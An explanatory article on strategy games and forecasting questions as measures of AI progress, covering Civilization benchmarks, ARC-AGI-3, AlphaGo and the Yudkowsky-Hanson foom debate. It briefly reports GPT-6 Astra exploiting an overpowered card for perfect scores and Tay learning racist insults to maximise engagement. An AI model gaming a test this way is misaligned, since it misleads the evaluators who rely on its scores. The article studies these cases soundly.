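# Strategy games and "least impressive task" questions as measures of AI progress

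## The two tests and the terms they rely on

Strategy games and "least impressive task" questions are two informal ways of judging progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In the game test, an AI plays a long, open-ended strategy game such as *Civilization*, and observers see whether it can master the game. The result is evidence about what an AI can do now. For the forecasting question, people name the least impressive thing they are very confident AI will not do within a set time, usually two years. Once that time is up, their answers are evidence about how well they understood where AI was going.

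Liam Wilkinson (2026) advocates the game test in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*. Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments at the Tony Blair Institute, had earlier written GovBench, a quiz of 3,497 multiple-choice questions on British legislation, parliamentary procedure and official guidance. Models did extremely well on it, and Wilkinson concluded that it measured recall. Governing requires holding a goal across hundreds of decisions and noticing when circumstances have changed. *Civilization VI* seemed to test both abilities, which no set of multiple-choice questions does.

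The forecasting question comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes putting it to a panel of researchers who mostly agreed that human-level AI was far off. He reasoned that anyone who could rule out some AI achievements for the next ten years should be able to list much smaller ones to rule out for the next two.

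### A game of Civilization

*Civilization* is a series of computer games that began in 1991 and now has seven main entries. It belongs to the 4X genre, short for "explore, expand, exploit and exterminate". Each player builds an empire and tries to outgrow, outwit or conquer the others over hundreds of turns.

A player starts in antiquity with a few units on an almost entirely hidden map and first founds a city. The city grows by drawing food from the land around it, and it produces building capacity, money, science and culture. Every turn, the player moves units, decides what each city should build next and picks a technology to research. Technologies lead to other technologies, from pottery to spaceflight, and each one makes new buildings or weapons available. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which connected language models to *Civilization VI*, reports that the game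 has 67 technologies across eight eras and a map of roughly 4,000 hexagonal tiles. The computer generates new terrain for each new map, so a player cannot memorize one opening and repeat it.

Other civilizations do the same things elsewhere on the map. People can play them, but in most AI tests they are built-in opponents, the scripted computer players that ship with the game and often receive bonuses at higher difficulty settings. A player can trade with, ally with, spy on or attack them. Much of what they do is hidden, because the map shows current activity only near the player's own units and cities.

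*Civilization VI* offers six ways to win. A player can complete a series of space projects, attract enough tourists through culture, capture every rival's original capital, convert the other civilizations to one religion, collect enough diplomatic points, or have the highest score when the turns run out. A player who watches only for armies will therefore miss a rival who is close to winning without having threatened anyone.

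Early decisions also compound. By turn 200, an extra city founded on turn 60 has produced science and money for decades of game time, and a district built on the wrong tile stays there for good. Wilkinson estimates that a player has perhaps 10,000 possible actions at the start and, borrowing an estimate from related games, 10^166 per turn near the end. Most of those actions are pointless, so the figure overstates the difficulty. The harder part is probably that a bad choice may do no visible harm for a hundred turns.

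In Go, unlike in *Civilization*, both players see the entire board, each has one opponent, and the only aim is to finish with more territory. In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a resource-growth game, the player makes paperclips one click at a time, sells them, buys machines that make more, and continues until the whole universe has become paperclips. The skill lies in deciding what to buy and when. *Civilization* poses the same growth problem but adds neighbours who have their own plans.

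### Two kinds of AI player

A specialist system learns one game by self-play training. It plays both sides, at first choosing moves almost at random. After each game, training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This cycle repeats for millions of games. Google DeepMind's Alpha series, which includes the Go program AlphaGo, mastered chess and Go this way. Systems trained like this can have odd weaknesses. A news article, *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*, describes Go positions that would lose to a relative newcomer but easily beat a Go-playing AI.

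A language-model agent, by contrast, is built on a general-purpose model, which can also write code and answer questions about tax law but has no built-in connection to any game. A scaffold, meaning the software around the model, provides that connection. It sends the model text, the model replies with a command, and the scaffold carries out the command in the game and returns the result as more text. Andrews and colleagues gave their models 76 such commands, or tools, and a single game takes thousands of calls.

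A model playing this way learns about an enemy soldier near a city only when it calls the tool that lists nearby units, whereas a person would see the soldier on the screen. To help with this, Andrews and colleagues gave every model a playbook of more than 200 lines, with advice on when to expand and what to check every twenty turns. They also required a diary entry each turn. A generic scaffold, by comparison, contains nothing made for the specific game.

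Benchmarks differ in how much of the playing the model does. In an unrelated benchmark also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses the older game *Civilization V*, the model chooses technologies, policies and the kind of victory to aim for, and adjusts 34 settings such as how aggressively to fight. The game's built-in AI then moves the units. Because the setup matters so much, Chen, Cheng and colleagues treat a model and its setup together as the "player". When they added summaries written by a weaker model, Kimi-K2.5's rating rose by 67 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 99, on a scale like the one used in chess. A claim that a model plays *Civilization* at a certain level is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup.

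The two kinds of player can also play the same game. *CivRealm* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents an environment inspired by *Civilization* that gives arrays of numbers to systems that learn by playing and text to language models. Chen and colleagues note that neither kind got far in a full game at the time.

But suppose one of each did win. A win by the self-play system would show that enormous amounts of practice with that training method are enough to win the game. It would not show whether the system could do anything else. Normally it could not, and if the rules changed, it would have to be trained again from the start. Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his view, people learned mostly that chess is easier than they had thought, since a machine could play it with techniques that did not generalize.

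A win by the language model would be more interesting, because the abilities behind it existed before anyone connected the model to the game. The abilities that let it plan a war economy might also let it plan a software project. That inference holds only if the developer did not train the model specifically on the game, the scaffold did not supply the strategy, and the model did more than follow a guide from its training data. A 200-line playbook or a built-in AI that handles the fighting adds some human judgement to the result.

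### Benchmarks, baselines and forecasts

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions or games. Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, ranks models on chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, chess is meant to test logical thinking, poker the handling of risk, and Werewolf communication and the detection of lies.

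*Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. GovBench was nearly saturated when it was released. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, scored 94% with no preparation, and three weeks of extra training added 1.37 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 99.26%. Games can saturate quickly too, although harder difficulty settings can delay this. In October 2026, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI reported in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models, which could barely win the card game months earlier, were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

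A *human baseline* is the score that people of stated skill get under the same rules as the model, after a stated amount of practice. Without one, readers can't tell whether 12 points out of 21 is a good score. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a careful baseline that the research group Epoch AI collected for its test based on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out early, and paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for good scores. Participants played through a text interface on the same game engine as the models and had up to ten playthroughs, of which only the last two counted. The best player scored the full 21 points.

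Most baselines are smaller than that, and small ones can mislead. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, five players with known ratings tried a set of 20 positions. The strongest, rated 2400, solved 15, as did a player rated 2035, but one rated 2265 solved only 10. With so few people and puzzles, a result described as "better than a 2265-rated player" could mean little.

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers, or of strategy guides, in a model's training data. People have posted advice about *Civilization* online for decades, and Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have read some of it. They point out that models must still adapt during every run, with incomplete information. That is a fair defence against the concern about memorized moves, but a weaker one against memorized principles, since "found more cities early" is good advice on nearly any map.

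Epoch AI has dealt with the problem by choosing games that models are unlikely to know, such as the fairly obscure *Earthborne Rangers*. For its *Mystery Game Puzzles*, it also kept the game's name, the prompt and the example positions secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the puzzles are any good.

The forecasting question relies on *calibration*, the match between a person's stated confidence and how often their predictions come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes a hundred predictions at 90% confidence, about ninety come true. Yudkowsky recounts that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later Fermi oversaw the first one. That miss alone does not show that Fermi was badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong about one in ten times at 90% confidence.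 Judging calibration takes many predictions, each with a numerical probability and resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. Answers to the forecasting question are harder to grade when people say only that they are "very confident" instead of giving a number.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over what a game score measures. A full game of *Civilization* takes hundreds of turns and ends in a single win or loss, which could reflect good planning, a favorable map or a helpful scaffold. High scores can also come from a narrow trick. Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score on more than half its attempts at *Earthborne Rangers* by exploiting one overpowered card, which the group then banned. The best human player had also used the card, and exploiting it could be seen as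 either cheating the test or excellent strategy.

A related dispute is whether models learn a game or recall what they have read about similar ones. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues that this matters because working out a strange game from scratch resembles working out a new job. Others doubt that results carry over beyond the game at all. Wilkinson compares the game to policy-making, where a policy that looks good today can cause trouble fifteen years later. That resemblance is a reason to run the test, but whether systems that play well also advise, manage or plan well outside the game is a separate empirical question.

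The dispute over the forecasting question is about whether AI has since done the things people confidently said it would not do, and what to conclude when it has.

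## The case for strategy games as a test of general ability

Supporters of using games to test AI make several arguments, which do not all favor the same kind of game. The most familiar is that a long strategy game requires many abilities at once. A *Civilization* player has to plan ahead, watch rivals, give up one goal for another and drop a plan that has stopped working. Scoring is also automatic, anyone can replay the game, and many people play it, so human results are available for comparison.

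### Many abilities at once

*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning problem in which a player must divide one pool of resources among technology, government, diplomacy, city development, expansion and the military. The only feedback is a final score that arrives long after the decisions behind it.

Suppose a city can build either a library or a unit of archers. The archers help at once if a neighbour attacks. The library helps only gradually, and not at all if the city falls. The right choice depends on what the neighbour is planning, which the player can only guess. Jin and colleagues found that existing language-model agents tended to favour urgent events, and that city development was the first investment they gave up. A test made of single decisions would probably miss this fault, because each decision to build archers looks sensible by itself.

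Wilkinson turned to *Civilization* because the GovBench quiz had measured only recall, and values the game partly because players must choose their own goal. Unlike someone taking a quiz, they must work out which of the six victories to pursue, given the terrain and their rivals.

Researchers can also learn more about why a model failed from a lost game than they usually can from a wrong quiz answer. Models in the *Civilization VI* benchmark must request most information, so Andrews and colleagues can check the log of a lost game to see whether the model lacked a crucial fact or never looked it up.

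Because a strategy game tests so many abilities together, a win shows that the player's abilities were good enough in total, but not that each one was good. For example, a player with a superb economy may win despite poor diplomacy.

### Opponents that get better

Google DeepMind and Kaggle make a different case for Game Arena, based on the faults of other tests. Google's August 2025 announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, points out that fixed sets of questions suffer from contamination and saturation. Asking people to judge the answers avoids both problems but makes the result depend on their tastes. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve.

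Every model in Game Arena plays every other model, with more than a hundred chess matches per pair, and the software connecting the models to the games is public. Google acknowledges that Stockfish, a specialist chess program, would beat any of them. But the language models were not built to play chess, so by this argument their play is evidence of general problem-solving.

Both players in chess can see the whole position, but people make most real decisions with incomplete information. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, models play both the villagers, who try to spot liars, and the werewolves, who lie, so Google can study deception where it harms nobody.

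Improving opponents keep a test from saturating, but the resulting rating only shows how models compare with one another. If every model has the same weakness, the ratings may never reveal it. The argument is also weaker for *Civilization*, where the built-in opponents become harder largely through bonuses, so a player who finds a flaw in their scripted behavior may be able to exploit it at every level.

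### Learning a game as a stand-in for learning a job

Epoch AI compares learning an unfamiliar game to learning a new job, so it cares more about whether a model improves than about how well it plays. An AI that could learn on the job would be useful even for work it had never seen in training. It would also be harder to test for safety, since it could pick up dangerous abilities after release.

For this purpose, the game should be obscure, and models should start out weak at it, with nothing obvious to stop them improving. Epoch AI also wanted a long game that mixes strategy with tactics and can be played through text, so that trouble interpreting images would not explain a poor score.

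*Earthborne Rangers* fits these requirements. Models play it 10 or 30 times, with instructions to maximize their score on the final fifth of those playthroughs. The strongest deck of cards may allow twice the score of the weakest, so a sensible player would try many decks in the early playthroughs. In the July 2026 report, the models hardly improved with practice.

A game as famous as *Civilization* is a poor choice by these standards, but Wilkinson's argument does not depend on the game being unfamiliar. In Wilkinson's view, a model that has memorized the strategy guides and still loses track of its plan shows the weakness that a quiz would miss.

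### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of benchmarks, gave the interest in learning a theoretical basis in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For a system that reaches a given level of skill across a set of tasks, a simplified version of the formula is:

intelligence = average over the tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

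*Generalization difficulty* is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *experience* is the practice it gets. *Scope* is the set of tasks, which must be wide to support a claim about general intelligence.

Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same win rate at *Civilization*, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They would tie in a league table, but the first would score as far more intelligent under the formula. A third player that also needs only 50 games, but has read thousands of strategy guides beforehand, would score lower than the first because it started with more knowledge.

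To test general ability with strategy games, the tester should use many games and needs to know how much the player practiced and what knowledge it started with, as well as its final score. Starting knowledge is the hardest of these to establish for a language model, because outsiders do not know everything in its training data or how much of that data the model can use.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, raises doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. A government choosing an AI adviser, for example, might reasonably care more about how good the advice is than how efficiently the system learned to give it.

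### Easy for people, hard for AI

The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains Chollet's benchmarks, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It argues that as long as such tasks exist, nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Games suit this search because their results are easy to check. In an early experiment, the foundation had 50 language models play about 2,800 matches of *Snake*, in which players steer growing snakes around a grid. Most of the models could not keep track of their own snake.

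Its later benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions this takes, which applies Chollet's idea of efficiency. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI systems.

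That gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% for the model. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It now calls the result a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world.

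The foundation's argument is therefore stronger for failures than for successes. If people can do a task and an AI cannot, that is good evidence that the AI lacks something, but success at the task does not rule out other gaps. Even a failure may not show which ability is missing. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games that imitate the original logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The copies were not exact, but the result suggests that much of the original difficulty lay in seeing the grid rather than in working out the rules.

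### Games that nobody has played before

Obscure games don't stay obscure once a benchmark uses them, because people discuss them online and the discussion can end up in training data. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating new games whenever testers need them. The first step in building its benchmark, gg-bench, was to have OpenAI's o1 model write rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games and a program to run each one, which cost $1,162 in total.

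In one of these games, *Prime Claim*, players take turns claiming the whole numbers from 1 to 25. Claiming a prime number adds its value to the player's score. Claiming a composite number does too, but it also adds the sum of that number's factors to the opponent's score. The higher total wins, so players have to weigh the value of each large number against the points their opponent would get.

The researchers then trained an opponent for each game through a million steps of self-play. After the first quarter of training, the opponent played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. In the real matches, it simulated 100 continuations from the current position before each move.

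Many of the 1,000 games were broken. Filters removed those that crashed or failed to finish within 100 moves. To ensure the rest were winnable, Verma and colleagues took versions of each opponent from four points in its training and had them play one another. They kept the 126 games in which one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the losing version as the language models' opponent.

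Each language model received the rules, the current board and a list of legal moves, and played every game 30 times. Models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7% and 10% of their matches. The reasoning models did better, with o3-mini winning 31%, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%. These models are now old, so the figures describe AI in early 2025. The scores were still low, because the stronger version of each opponent had beaten the same player 91% of the time on average.

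A model can't rely on memorized winning moves when the rules are new, although it may still recognize a familiar type of game. When the researchers used GPT-4o to design the games, only 10 of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were close to tic-tac-toe. The o1 games were more varied, but they were short. The filters also cut the share of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. gg-bench is therefore a good test of whether a model can adapt to new rules, but a poor test of whether it can hold a plan for hundreds of turns. No one has yet shown that a model can generate a working game as rich as *Civilization*.

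### What it would mean to master Civilization

"An AI masters *Civilization*" could describe achievements of very different sizes. A usable version of the claim has to settle at least nine matters, and one demanding but practical specification for *Civilization VI* would be:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Opponents | Seven built-in opponents |
| Difficulty | Deity, the hardest level |
| Map | A new map for every game, with all six victories available |
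| Scaffold | Generic: the rules, tools for reading the game and giving orders, and a notebook |
| Practice | 20 games, after which the model keeps its notes |
| Budget | At most $250 per game |
| Training ban | No training on *Civilization* or close copies of it |
| Number of games | 50 scored games, with no reloading of earlier saves |
| Pass mark | At least 40 wins, and a win rate no lower than that of experienced human players under the same rules |

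Replacing the built-in opponents with people would make the test much harder, since people notice an opponent's habits and can unite against whoever is ahead. Using other language models as opponents would produce a ranking, as in Game Arena, rather than an absolute standard. With a single opponent, the player would have no alliances to manage. If the difficulty were lowered to Prince, where the built-in opponents get no bonuses, a pass would show only basic competence, not mastery. Andrews and colleagues use Prince for their baseline scenario.

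Andrews and colleagues fix the map in each scenario so that every model faces the same conditions. This makes comparisons fairer, but a player who practices on that map could win by remembering where the rivals and resources are. One of their scenarios permits only a military victory, so the model doesn't choose which kind of victory to pursue. Passing that scenario would be evidence that a model can fight a war, but little evidence that it can run a whole civilization.

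A pass would be weaker evidence of general ability if the prompt included a strategy playbook. As ARC Prize explains in its account of *Snake*, the more of the developer's own intelligence goes into the prompt, the less the test measures the model's reasoning. Besides banning strategy advice, a test specification has to describe how the model's memory works, because memory settings can change scores without adding any knowledge of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

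The amount of practice allowed changes what a strategy game tests. For the preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compared only the first attempts of people and AI systems, to separate learning from memorization. With no practice games, a pass at *Civilization* would show that a model's existing abilities were enough. With 20, it could also reflect learning from play, and the tester would have to compare early and late games to distinguish the two. With a million, the test would measure what a model can achieve with a huge amount of experience. Practice also helps some people more than others. Wilkinson has played for more than 500 hours and claims to be "mediocre" at best.

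A full game in the *Civilization VI* benchmark costs about $31 to $229 and takes two to eight hours, so all 70 practice and scored games would cost roughly $2,200 to $16,000. Without a spending limit, a developer could run many copies of a model and let them vote on every move, and a pass would show what is possible at any price. A pass under a tight limit would show that the ability is cheap enough to use. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours.

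Without a ban on training for the test games, a pass would be only weak evidence of general ability, and the wording of the ban matters. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but one submission used weights from additional reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. A ban that names only the test games would allow months of training on very similar games. No ban can remove what a model has already learned from strategy guides. To check for this, testers could borrow from gg-bench and change the rules in some games, for example by rearranging the order of technologies. A large drop in the win rate would suggest that the model had relied on remembered advice.

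If eight players are equally good, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning a game and about a 74% chance of winning at least one of ten, so a single win picked from several attempts is weak evidence of skill. After eight wins in ten games, a player's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. After 40 wins in 50, the range narrows to about 67% to 89%. Banning reloads matters as much as playing many games, because a player who can return to an earlier save can repeat a battle until it goes well. *civ6-mcp* (Wilkinson, 2026) excludes runs that do this.

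The pass mark for a strategy game should depend on how well people play under the same conditions. Forty wins would be impressive if experienced people managed 20, and less so if they managed 48. The choice of people also matters. ARC-AGI-3 originally used the second-best human result on each level as its standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, since one unlucky early choice could put the standard out of reach. ARC Prize now uses the median among people who completed the level. That is a fairer measure of ordinary ability, but matching the median of everyone who has ever finished a game of *Civilization* would not show mastery of it.

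## The case that skill at games does not carry over to real strategy

Critics of the game test argue that winning at Go or *Civilization* is weak evidence of strategic ability anywhere else. In nearly all games, the rules are fixed and known to the players, the possible moves are limited to a set list, the score is clear, starting again is easy, and opponents must follow the same rules. None of these conditions fully holds in running a business, a war or a government department. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

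The argument also depends on an often unstated premise, that the player wins by exploiting those features. If a player won through general abilities such as planning and weighing evidence, the differences between the game and the world would matter much less. A test can be useful without resembling what it predicts. For example, reading letters off a wall is nothing like driving, but it helps show who can drive safely. Go is the best-documented case of how a player wins.

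### How Go and Civilization compare with real strategy

Go's rules fit on a page. *Civilization* has far more, and players learn many of their consequences only by playing, but the software applies them consistently. In expanded versions of *Civilization VI*, players can vote in a World Congress to change some rules temporarily, but they can choose only from resolutions that the designers wrote. Outside a game, a legislature can rewrite the tax code halfway through a company's five-year plan, perhaps because a competitor lobbied for it.

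A Go player can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass. A *Civilization* player has 10^166 possible actions per turn, by Wilkinson's figure, but still chooses from a fixed list. No player can propose a shared currency or bribe an enemy general unless a programmer has allowed for it, whereas real strategists sometimes succeed by thinking of an option that nobody had listed. Games against people are slightly more open, because human players can make promises and threats that the software does not enforce.

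The goals in *Civilization* are closer to those of real strategy, since a player must choose which type of victory to pursue. But the game defines each type exactly, so the player never has to decide what would count as success. Domingos's example of a badly chosen goal is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. By Domingos's account, Tay learned to use racist insults because they engaged people best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

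Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people get to practice many times. Critics can agree and still object that real life rarely allows the practice. A government usually gets one attempt at a pension reform, while Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program, described below, trained on 21 million games of Go. A language model has to manage with far fewer attempts at *Civilization VI*, because 21 million games would cost roughly $650 million at about $31 each, the lowest cost in the *Civilization VI* benchmark. But it can still play several games, and losing one harms nobody.

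The opponents in *Civilization* have alliances and bonuses that make them more complicated than a single Go player, but they can only take actions the program allows. A real rival can break a contract, hire away key staff or ask a court to intervene.

*Civilization* is also closer to real strategy than Go because it hides information from players. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student working on poker, complained to Quanta Magazine that most AI researchers had neglected hidden information. His program Libratus had already finished $1.7 million ahead of four poker professionals in a 20-day contest in 2017. In early 2018 the magazine reported that AI still could not beat top players at *StarCraft II*, a war game with a partly hidden map, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's grandmaster rank the following year. Each program was trained for a single game, so their success shows that such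 training can overcome hidden information but doesn't show that the resulting skill is useful elsewhere.

Researchers can't assume that an AI's game score predicts its performance elsewhere, so they have to measure the link afresh. Supporters of game tests also point out that employers set puzzles and armies run war games. Those tests are for people, who are broadly alike, and researchers can compare their scores with how they later perform at work. Someone who plays chess well can almost certainly also follow a conversation and plan a holiday, but Deep Blue could do neither.

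### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero chose their moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. That gives roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences of moves, far too many to check. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how two main neural networks helped AlphaGo examine only a tiny share of them.

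The *policy network* suggested moves. It learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that won. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete games, it memorized the outcomes, because successive positions differ by only one stone. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a separate game.

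AlphaGo combined the networks in a *tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. At every step of a simulation, the program chose the move *a* with the highest value of:

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) ÷ (1 + N(a))

Here, Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries promising moves early but soon switches to others if the results are poor. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It used this score to update Q for every move that led to that position. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often.

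AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped its quick playouts (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

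AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it ran 800 simulations before each training move. Looking ahead usually produces a better choice than the network's first guess, so training pushed the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. It did this by reducing the following quantity:

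(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result, z (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and the network's prediction, v. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, get closer to those produced by the search, π. The third penalizes large network weights, θ. A better network improves the next search, which produces better move probabilities for training the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialized chips.

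### The need for a simulator

Every simulation in AlphaZero's search depends on knowing what position a move would lead to. AlphaZero could work this out exactly because its developers had given it the rules. A program that had to guess would build up errors. If it predicted each step correctly 99% of the time, it would get all of a 50-step sequence right only about 61% of the time. Self-play also depends on a simulator, since no program could play millions of games in the real world.

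Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous game results came from settings researchers could simulate perfectly. A simulation could teach a robot basic physics, but not the details of touch it would need to screw on a bottle cap. Simulating a trade negotiation would be harder still, because the result depends on what the other side wants and fears.

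DeepMind later relaxed the requirement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned its own model of each game. The model had to predict good moves, immediate rewards and the eventual winner, which MuZero used for planning, but it did not have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set records across 57 Atari video games.

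This weakens the claim that planning requires a perfect simulator, but MuZero still needed an environment to train in. Its main Atari run used 20 billion frames of play. The method also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) notes that MuZero has also been used commercially for video compression. Compression is very different from a board game, but it has a measurable score, and a failed attempt does little harm.

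*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that mastered chess could not play Go.

This objection applies less to language models, because they have their abilities before anyone connects them to a game. If one wins without millions of practice games, easy restarts can't explain the win, although fixed rules and a clear goal may still have helped. The objection still applies to specialist systems, which people continue to build, including a self-play program for *Slay the Spire*.

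### What came of the 2016 victory

Shortly after the match with Lee, Google described AlphaGo's learning methods as general-purpose and said it hoped to use them on other problems, but acknowledged being "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly perform the full range of human intellectual tasks.

Ten years later, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, lists what followed. AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work. AlphaProof learned to prove mathematical statements and, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms and found a new way to multiply matrices. Hassabis adds that Google's latest general-purpose language models, the Gemini models, use some techniques from AlphaGo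 and AlphaZero.

Hassabis has an obvious interest in tracing these successes back to AlphaGo, and the connection is stronger for some than for others. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from known protein structures, not from self-play. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Formal proof resembles a game because its rules are exact, software can check each proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. AlphaEvolve has similar advantages, because a computer can run each candidate program and score it.

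AlphaGo's methods therefore spread well beyond Go, most clearly to problems that share the features on the critics' list. This supports the critics' view of where such methods work, but it also shows that they work on a larger and more valuable set of problems than the word "game" suggests. None of these successes involved outmanoeuvring people whose aims were unclear.

Hassabis also distinguishes creativity within a game from true invention, which he considers more demanding and which would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo showed the first kind in its second game against Lee, when it played a move so odd that commentators thought it was a mistake, though it later proved decisive. His distinction is close to the critics' complaint about closed lists of moves.

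### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether one small AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could be enough. Hanson expected progress to depend on many specialized parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge, supplied by many companies.

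In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the new program as evidence for the first view. AlphaGo Zero was stronger without the centuries of human Go knowledge that its predecessor had used. Its design was also simpler, and one laboratory built it without buying components from a wider industry. Within about two years, computers went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if even a narrow system could improve so quickly with so few parts, Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress looked weaker.

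Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was, in Hanson's view, a welcome addition, but little evidence of how many tools a system with abilities as broad as a whole economy's would need. In Hanson's experience, most software problems require complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part.

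Both therefore accepted that skill at Go was not general skill. They disagreed about whether Go was representative of how AI would develop, which a single game could not settle. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and a lot of computing power to beat more specialized programs. These models are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view of design than Go was, because they handle many kinds of task, but they do not show that one project could get far ahead of all the others.

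In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also suggests what evidence would be persuasive, such as single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. Another suggestion is that the automation of American jobs over time could serve as a measure of AI progress. This would avoid the problem of transfer, since it measures paid work directly.

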